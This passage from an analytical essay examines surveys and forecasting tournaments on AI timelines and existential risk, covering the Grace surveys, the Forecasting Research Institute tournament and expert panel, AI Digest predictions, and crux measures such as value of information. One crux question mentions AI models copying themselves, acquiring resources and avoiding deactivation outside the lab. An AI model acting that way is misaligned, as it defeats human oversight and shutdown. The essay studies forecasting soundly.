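| AI advances cause it within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |

None of these questions is conditional on HLMI existing, but only the 100-year version sets a deadline, which ties it most directly to a timeline. The team introduced that version in 2023, so there is no earlier answer to compare it with. A comparison might not have shown much, because the average risk within 100 years was about nine-tenths of the average risk with no deadline. This suggests that respondents already expected most of the danger to fall within 100 years.

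The two repeated versions don't rule out an update either. Only 149 people answered the general version in 2022. Its mean rose by half a percentage point the following year, but with samples of these sizes, the true change in the profession's average could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of three points to a rise of four. An increase from about 16% to 20% would matter a great deal, and this comparison could easily have missed it.

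The table does show a different incoherence, unrelated to timelines. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the average answer was higher for the question about losing control in both years. Separate groups answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted herself, but the survey team assigned people at random, so the averages should have been in the right order. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues call the answers to these questions "mostly consistent". That is fair given how widely respondents disagree, but a few words about the cause can shift the average by more than a year of AI progress did.

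### How a median can hide a change

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from an average of all respondents' probability curves, while the 5% probability of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, is a median. The two are hard to compare directly because averages and medians respond differently when respondents change their answers.

People tend to give round numbers, and a median that falls on a popular one tends to stay there. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About a fifth therefore chose 5% or slightly more, and the median was among those answers. Many respondents could have changed their answers without moving the median.

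The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If just over 2% more of the 2022 sample had answered 10% instead of 5%, that year's median would have been 10%. The headline finding in 2023 would then have been that researchers halved their estimate of the risk while bringing forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 13 years.

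The mean for an extremely bad outcome also fell, though one would expect it to rise if researchers think earlier AI is more dangerous. The fall could still be coherent if that year's events persuaded them that HLMI would be easier to handle. But there are reasons to doubt that they became much less worried. The means for the two repeated extinction questions hardly moved. And in 2022 only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the outcome question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the people who dropped out partway through in 2022 were less worried than those who continued, the 2022 mean was too high and the real fall was smaller.

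Critics also doubt the 5% because people unused to probabilities may write it when they mean something tiny. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published by Grace in October 2025, replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave answers above 10%, and it's unlikely that all of them meant tiny numbers. This seems right about large errors, though rounding can still hide small updates.

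### Who takes part

Most of the FAQ is about a different concern, that researchers who fear AI are more likely to fill in the survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Around 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but the survey didn't mention extinction until the third page, and many of them had probably left by then. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and another 5% had skipped the extinction question they saw, the medians would still have been 5%.

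The most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction, and their median estimate of the risk was also 5%.

The 85% who never replied could still skew the results. The team looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents in 2023 and found that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. The women who did respond expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier and gave higher risk estimates. A more representative sample might therefore have produced earlier HLMI forecasts and higher risk estimates. A vague invitation also can't correct for who goes into AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting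 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

A bias in who responds matters most for measuring updates if it changed between surveys. A sample that always leans towards worried people will give risk estimates that are too high, but it can still detect a rise or fall. Between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. Researchers with strong feelings either way may have become keener to answer. The response rate dropped only slightly, which is mildly reassuring, but the mix of respondents may still have changed.

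Neither a change in the mix of respondents nor wider recruitment probably accounts for much of the HLMI shift. In 2023, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample had grown by ten percentage points since 2022, the combined forecast would have moved by only about a year. The 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML closely matched the full sample, so wider recruitment is also an unlikely explanation. Most of the 13-year shift therefore looks like a real change in the profession's opinion, but because each survey drew a new sample, the results can't show whether the people who shortened their timelines also reconsidered the danger.

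The data could support a more modest test of whether respondents who expected HLMI earlier also gave higher risk estimates in the same survey year. Everyone was supposed to get the outcome question, most also got the HLMI timing question, and the anonymised answers are public. Such a pattern wouldn't prove that people update coherently, but it would give some idea of how large a change to look for.

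### Measurements since 2023

Grace's team ran a fourth round of the survey in 2024. AI Impacts said in its October 2025 FAQ that the results were "coming soon", but its blog still listed none in May 2026. Researchers therefore still use the 2023 answers as the human benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November, compares 241 language models' answers to the survey's general extinction question with those of the 1,321 people who answered it in 2023.

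Opinion among researchers may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, about 35% of respondents to Grace's survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions are too different for the gap to measure a change. Nor can a researcher's risk estimate be inferred from her policy preference. She might want to slow down because she thinks the risk has risen from 5% to 20%, or because she has always put it at 5% and now thinks there is less time to deal with it.

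Other researchers have deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers that included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The centre says the survey "suggests not" in answer to the title question. This is consistent with the 5% median, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which she may regard as nearly certain. An open question is better for finding out what is on people's minds, but its answers can't be used in the law of total probability.

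AI safety leaders estimate a much higher risk than the researchers in Grace's survey. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees before the event. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

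The gap between those numbers and the 5% and 2047 of 2023 is not evidence of an update. Most of the summit's guests had already concluded that these risks were worth devoting their careers to. Their risk question covered catastrophe from any cause, whereas Grace's covered only AI. Their definition of AGI required the ability to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, a lower bar than Grace's, which was doing every task better and more cheaply than a human worker. The guests also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

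Unlike the headline figures from Grace's surveys, the summit survey compares each person's timeline with the same person's risk estimate. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.25, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means later dates always go with lower risks. Timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with 59 people even that could be due to chance.

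A weak relationship between AGI dates and risk estimates is not evidence of incoherence here. The risk question had a deadline of 2100, but every respondent's 50% date for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, so most of them presumably thought AGI was very likely to arrive well before the deadline. Moving the date five years earlier would hardly change the chance of arrival by 2100. Any remaining link must come mostly from how dangerous respondents think AGI would be if it arrived early, or from a general outlook that makes some of them expect both rapid progress and disaster.

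## Do the same people revise their forecasts when progress outruns them?

A panel rules out a change in who answers, and it also makes small shifts in opinion much easier to detect. Experts disagree with one another far more than most of them change their minds in a year, and all of that disagreement adds noise when researchers compare fresh samples. In a panel, researchers subtract each person's first answer from their second, which cancels much of that noise. If r is the correlation between first and second answers, the standard error of the average change is √(1 − r) times the standard error from two fresh samples, each the size of the panel. With r at 0.8, 200 people who answer twice measure the change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,000 each.

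Panels have their own weaknesses. Members drop out, and those who stay may not represent the original group. Few people remember the number they wrote a year ago, so someone whose view hasn't changed may write 10% the first time and 15% the second. These differences largely cancel out in an average, but they make individuals seem to change their minds more than they do.

### The researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

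For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Of these, 84 replied (24%), and the team could match 49 usable answers to the same person's earlier ones. They kept the 2016 definition of HLMI for this group but used a slightly easier one for researchers contacted for the first time.

The 49 pushed their combined 50% date for HLMI back by 14 years, from 2062 to 2076. Comparing the whole 2016 sample with the newly contacted researchers would have suggested that almost nothing had happened, since that date went only from 2058 to 2060. (Zhang's team combined the 2016 answers by a different method from Grace's, so their date differs slightly from the 2061 given earlier.)

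The 14-year shift could easily be chance. Repeatedly shuffling the labels that marked answers as coming from 2016 or 2019 produced gaps of that size often enough that the real one was not statistically significant. With 49 people who disagree by decades, a few changed answers can move the combined date a long way. The result also depended on the question format. A separate test found a significant change among people who gave probabilities for set years (p = 0.03), but no sign of one among those who gave years for set probabilities (p = 0.86). If the respondents had come to expect HLMI later, both formats should have shown it.

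It is also not clear that progress had outrun their forecasts. Across all the milestones in the 2016 survey, the respondents' forecasts implied that about four would be reached by the start of 2022. Only two were, which is within the range the forecasts allowed. Some milestones did come early. Computers beat top professionals at poker in July 2019, about two years before respondents had thought it 50% likely to happen. An AI system beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, and they had expected that in late 2033. Given this mixed record, a researcher who moved her date for HLMI later was not obviously ignoring the evidence.

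The study can't show whether the 49 changed their minds about the danger, because Zhang and colleagues combined the panel's answers about HLMI's long-run effects with those of the new respondents. The combined group of 373 people was slightly more optimistic on average than respondents in 2016, though again the difference was not significant. Among the new respondents, they found no relationship between how good people expected the outcomes to be and when they expected HLMI.

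### A tournament designed to change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then refined them in teams, writing out their reasons and answering objections.

Paying people for accurate forecasts of the year 2100 is impractical, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring* for questions that resolve after 2030. Each participant gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer those predictions were, the higher the score. The organisers also paid bonuses for explanations that other participants found persuasive. These payments gave people a reason to understand the other side, but nobody would lose money by keeping a mistaken long-run forecast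 of their own.

By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert's figure was several times higher. The median estimates that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also gives medians for all causes combined by 2100. Superforecasters put catastrophe at 9% and extinction at 1%, while experts put them at 20% and 6%. The groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

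The gap on AI extinction is large as a ratio, but closing it would not have required overwhelming evidence. Suppose two people each held one group's median forecast. If each had treated the other's case as evidence favouring the other's view by a little under three to one, they would have met at about 1%. After four months of argument, neither group gave the other's views nearly that much weight.

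Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing weak evidence. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when the risk of an embarrassing result was further in the future. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

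The first of these findings is weak support, because a coherent person who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would also give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger because it concerns a fact about the present, namely what other participants believed. Someone who learns that her colleagues are much less worried than she supposed has learned something relevant, unless she has good reason to discount their judgment. Some participants may have had such a reason, since some superforecasters probably knew little about AI and some experts had spent years on the question before they arrived.

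There are also more mundane explanations. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the format, which relied on written threads among mostly anonymous teammates. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and typically waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. A superforecaster recalled that participants had nearly three months to persuade each other on 59 questions, but that the discussion stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. According to a commenter, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Another participant remembered teammates who gave some events a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Forecasters who make that error within a single form are unlikely to be updating carefully between stages.

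The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the tournament compared many people who already accepted the case for AI risk with people who mostly did not.

It also tested how participants responded to arguments rather than to AI progress. They made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

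### Who saw the progress coming?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than most participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (a reading test that uses long passages). AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

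| What happened | Chance superforecasters had given it | Chance experts had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The result in each row is two to four times as likely under the experts' view of AI progress as under the other group's. The four results are not independent, because they all stem from language models improving faster than expected. If they were independent, a reader who started out undecided could multiply the ratios and favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1, but the combined evidence is probably much closer in strength to that of a single row.

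These results also don't show that specialists generally forecast better than generalists. Specialists in both AI and climate expected faster progress in their own fields than superforecasters did, but that progress occurred only in AI. The climate specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from climate specialists.

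Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin, but the typical participant did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change.

Short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Part of the reason may be that the accuracy score mixed AI questions with others on bioweapons, nuclear weapons and clean energy, so someone who foresaw the MATH result could have lost that advantage by misjudging the price of hydrogen. A correlation based only on the AI questions would be a fairer test of whether people who foresaw AI progress also saw more danger in it, although it would be noisy with so few questions.

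A survey after the tournament gives a rough upper limit on how much a superforecaster's risk estimate should have risen after these surprises. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. When told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%. The comparison is loose because the second question did not specify that AI had to be the cause. Still, if someone with those two beliefs became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, and nothing else changed, her estimate should rise to no more than about 1%. A few benchmark results justify much less certainty than that, so the correct update is a fraction of a percentage point, though it could be a large proportional increase, perhaps a doubling.

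The accuracy report compares old forecasts with outcomes, so it shows which forecasters had reason to update. To learn whether they did, researchers would have to survey the same people again.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it recruits the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. The second survey, reported in the panel's *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. Another 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part.

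Most waves cover new questions. The eighth, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an old one. The question, from the summer of 2025, was how AI would rank by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each person spread 100% probability across the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average level each person expected.

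| | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times. Of these, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Some of them may still have revised their views a good deal, because a whole level is the difference between credit cards and electricity.

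The experts' average shift is small but probably real. If individual changes follow a bell curve, the share of people who moved by more than a level implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. With roughly 200 experts among the 264, the standard error of their average change would be about 0.06 levels, and the average rise of 0.20 levels is about three times that. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% nine months later, though some may have moved down to that answer from a higher level. Among superforecasters, "technology of the century" replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice.

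The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. In the tournament, months of argument had produced hardly any convergence. This panel converged as events unfolded, although its members weren't paid to persuade one another. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that news reduces disagreement more than argument does. But it fits the tournament's scoring, which showed that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts and so had more to correct.

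Progress had outrun some of the panel's forecasts. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, panellists predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030.

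That miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader of the report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. Each of the leading models had solved one when the panel made its forecasts. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The top quarter of superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, so the result did not surprise everyone on the panel.

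Progress also nearly overtook the panel's forecasts while the eighth wave was still open. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. When the wave opened on 20 April, the longest task any model could complete with 80% reliability took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the growth panellists had expected over eight months had arrived in under three weeks. Most of them had probably answered by then, so their views on AI's impact by 2040 could not have taken it into account.

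The panel's forecasts on METR's measure also may not fit together. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate models would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the eight-hour mark, the median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2030, which implies that doubling would slow to roughly once every three years after 2026. The superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. These are only group medians, and an expert could have a reason to expect progress to stall. But forecasters who expect the trend to continue until December and then slow sharply are likely to be surprised again.

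Comparing group averages can't show whether the surprises caused the shift in expected impact. Because the same people answer every wave, the institute could check whether the panellists who most underestimated AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro also raised their expectations of AI's impact the most. If they did, that would be good evidence that people revise their views about AI's effects when they learn about its capabilities.

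### Impact is not risk

Silver's scale measures the size of AI's impact on society, whether good, bad or both, so a rise of 0.20 doesn't show whether experts now think AI is more dangerous. In the eighth wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive overall.

The scale doesn't measure timelines either. The Forecasting Research Institute first collected dates for AGI in the eighth wave, so there are no earlier answers to compare. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median date if that happens. Together, the two medians imply only about a 40% chance that it happens by 2050.

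The catastrophe question described earlier came from the ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The median forecasts by 2100 were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also gives medians of 1% and 5% by 2050, and 0.08% and 1% by 2030. The tenth wave, in June and July, was about benefits and did not repeat the catastrophe question. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress. They also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher under rapid progress. So these experts associate rapid progress with a fivefold increase in the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and with over a million fewer deaths from these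 diseases in 2050. Someone who came to expect rapid progress could therefore move up Silver's scale because of either the greater risk or the health benefits.

Through its tenth wave, the panel had been asked about catastrophic risk only once, so its answers cannot show whether estimates changed. When the institute repeats the question, the answers will be hard to interpret unless it also considers how likely each panellist thinks each scenario is. It has asked about this before, but the wording of that question drew criticism. If an expert holds the median conditional estimates and moves ten percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid, her estimate of overall risk by 2100 should rise 0.8 percentage points, even if her estimates within each scenario stay the same.

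Events have already come close to settling one of the panel's questions, about how governments would respond to AI. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

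### Why a surprising year may settle little

If AI progress beats expectations for a year, it seems that people who expected powerful AI soon should gain credibility and people who expected it late should revise their forecasts. How much they should revise depends on whether the two groups had predicted different things for that year.

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, allows a check. It collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The participants were mostly early in their careers, and very worried. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. (Among the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey, 38% gave at least 10%.)

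They predicted scores on five benchmarks that test skills useful for AI research.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
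| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a reference solution by human experts. These forecasts are much better than those in the 2022 tournament, though they covered only the year ahead, and the forecasters already expected fast progress.

People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did very slightly better, by an amount that could be chance. The similar accuracy may be partly because the median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so a general tendency to guess high would have hurt on the first and helped on the second.

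Under Bayes' rule, a year of results should multiply the odds on short timelines by the probability of those results if short timelines are right, divided by their probability if long timelines are right. Suppose those probabilities are 50% and 45%. Someone who began the year evenly divided should then end it giving short timelines a 53% chance. Even astonishing results should barely change the odds if both camps considered them about equally likely.

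People can have long timelines without expecting benchmarks to rise slowly, because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close HLMI is. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland, who ran the poll on risk by arrival date, had a median of around 2031 for AGI at the time. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. A high score on FrontierMath would surprise neither of them much. Benchmark problems tend to be tidy, with quick feedback and a clear goal, whereas AI research involves huge code bases and many people working at once. Lifland and Erdil disagree about whether skill at benchmarks will soon lead to skill at research, and another high score wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

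Other studies also find that near-term and long-run views are only loosely connected. In the 2019 sample of newly contacted researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* found no correlation between when people expected particular milestones and when they expected HLMI. Between 2016 and 2019, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel moved about 25 years earlier, while their forecast for HLMI hardly changed. In the persuasion tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. If someone who assigns a 20% chance to extinction and someone who assigns 0.1% find the same three years of progress equally unsurprising, their estimates can coherently stay as far apart as before.

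This argument has limits. The longer-timeline group in the AI Digest survey was not very sceptical, since 90% of all participants expected HLMI by 2040, so the results can't show how people who expect it in 2070 would have fared. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' and superforecasters' predictions about AI differed by a factor of about two to four, so the results should have shifted opinion about the pace of progress at least somewhat. Near-term surprises are informative when the camps made different near-term predictions, which researchers can check in advance.

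Forecasters who update on capabilities must still predict the effects of those capabilities, and the AI Digest participants were less reliable at that. They predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sees the same split in Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions in which the technical claims held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Nardo thinks politics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out, so a good record of forecasting capabilities will become less useful.

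One AI Digest question that came close to asking about danger was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecast was 30%, and the rating went up. Epoch AI read participants' reasons and found that many had focused on whether a model could invent a new kind of threat, which they rightly thought unlikely. They underestimated how soon a model could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, which could also raise the rating. These participants had predicted the year's benchmark scores fairly well but misjudged what a model with those scores would allow someone to do, so a better forecast of the scores would not have corrected their mistake.

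## What do forecasters say would change their minds?

A panel survey shows whether people have changed their minds. Researchers can also ask people in advance how likely some event is by 2030 and how worried they would be if it happened. The answers show whether each person expects a given advance in AI to change their view of the danger.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up on its 2022 tournament by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The researchers asked participants to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their view of this risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

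### Measuring an update in advance

One participant, whom the researchers call Yael, put the risk at 22.9%. A candidate crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Yael gave this a 31.5% chance. If it happened, Yael's risk estimate would be 30.5%, and if it didn't, 19.4%. Weighting the two by their chances gives

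0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

which is the estimate Yael started with. It has to be. Anyone who expects to be more worried, on average, once the answer is in should be more worried already. So a coherent person's expected *change* is always zero, but the expected *size* of the change is not. Yael has a 31.5% chance of going up by 7.6 percentage points and a 68.5% chance of going down by 3.5, an average movement of 4.8 points.

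This check is a weaker test of coherence than it looks. The researchers asked participants for the chance of each crux and for the risk if it happened. They then calculated the risk if it didn't happen as the number that makes the sum equal the overall risk forecast. The check could fail only if that number fell outside 0 to 100%.

Percentage points are a poor measure for very small risks. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the danger, which the institute thinks often matters more than going from 15% to 18%. It therefore measures updates on a logarithmic scale. Its *value of information* (VOI) is

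VOI = P(C) × D(if yes) + P(not C) × D(if no)

where D is the distance between the old risk estimate, *o*, and the new one, *n*:

D = n log(n/o) + (1 − n) log((1 − n)/(1 − o))

With logarithms to base 10, the METR question has a VOI of 0.0032 for Yael. To make such numbers easier to interpret, the researchers divide them by the VOI of a perfect question, one whose answer reveals whether the catastrophe happens. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 22.9%, a perfect question has a VOI of 0.234, so the METR question has about 1.4% of the maximum VOI for Yael.

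### Two months of argument

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, or by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view.

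| Median risk by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

By the end, each side could state the other's arguments much as the other side would, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of this was due to the sceptics. Three of the six said they had been encouraged by how seriously governments and the public were taking AI after the recent release of GPT-4. One of these three had gone from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. It was coherent for these people to lower their risk estimates after a striking advance in AI, because the advance had also changed their view of how society would respond.

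### Which events would matter

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into 33 questions. Each person spent about ten minutes per question, except for four questions that got about an hour each. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not satisfy the law of total probability.

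| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or similar finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% | 32% | 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
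| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| US economy grows by 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The last two rows matter most for anyone who expects capability news to change risk estimates. AI solving new mathematics would barely change the median sceptic's risk estimate, and it would leave the median concerned participant slightly *less* worried than if AI failed to do so. Several much-discussed developments, including fast economic growth and AI systems writing academic articles and popular apps, had no value as evidence for the median person on either side. If these participants moved their capability forecasts much earlier but kept their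 risk estimates the same, many of them would be doing what they had said they would do.

A longer-range question shows why an advance in AI can do little to change a group's average estimate of risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. But the 22 participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no net effect. One argument was that AI able to produce that much growth would be dangerously powerful. The other was that the growth could happen only if people were controlling AI fairly well. Both arguments are reasonable, and their effects on the group's average would partly cancel out.

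The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Superforecasters would be swayed if other superforecasters changed their minds, and people who admire alignment researchers would be swayed if those researchers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that trusted colleagues who changed their minds would probably have seen surprising new evidence. This reasoning is coherent, but it leaves open what that evidence would be.

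### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. The institute's second measure, *value of discrimination* (VOD), is how much their disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. A negative VOD means the disagreement should grow. The METR question had the highest VOD.

For that question, the researchers illustrate a typical pair with Yael and a sceptic they call Blake, who puts the risk at 0.2%. Yael's initial estimate is 22.7 percentage points higher.

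| | Chance of the METR finding | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap between them | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

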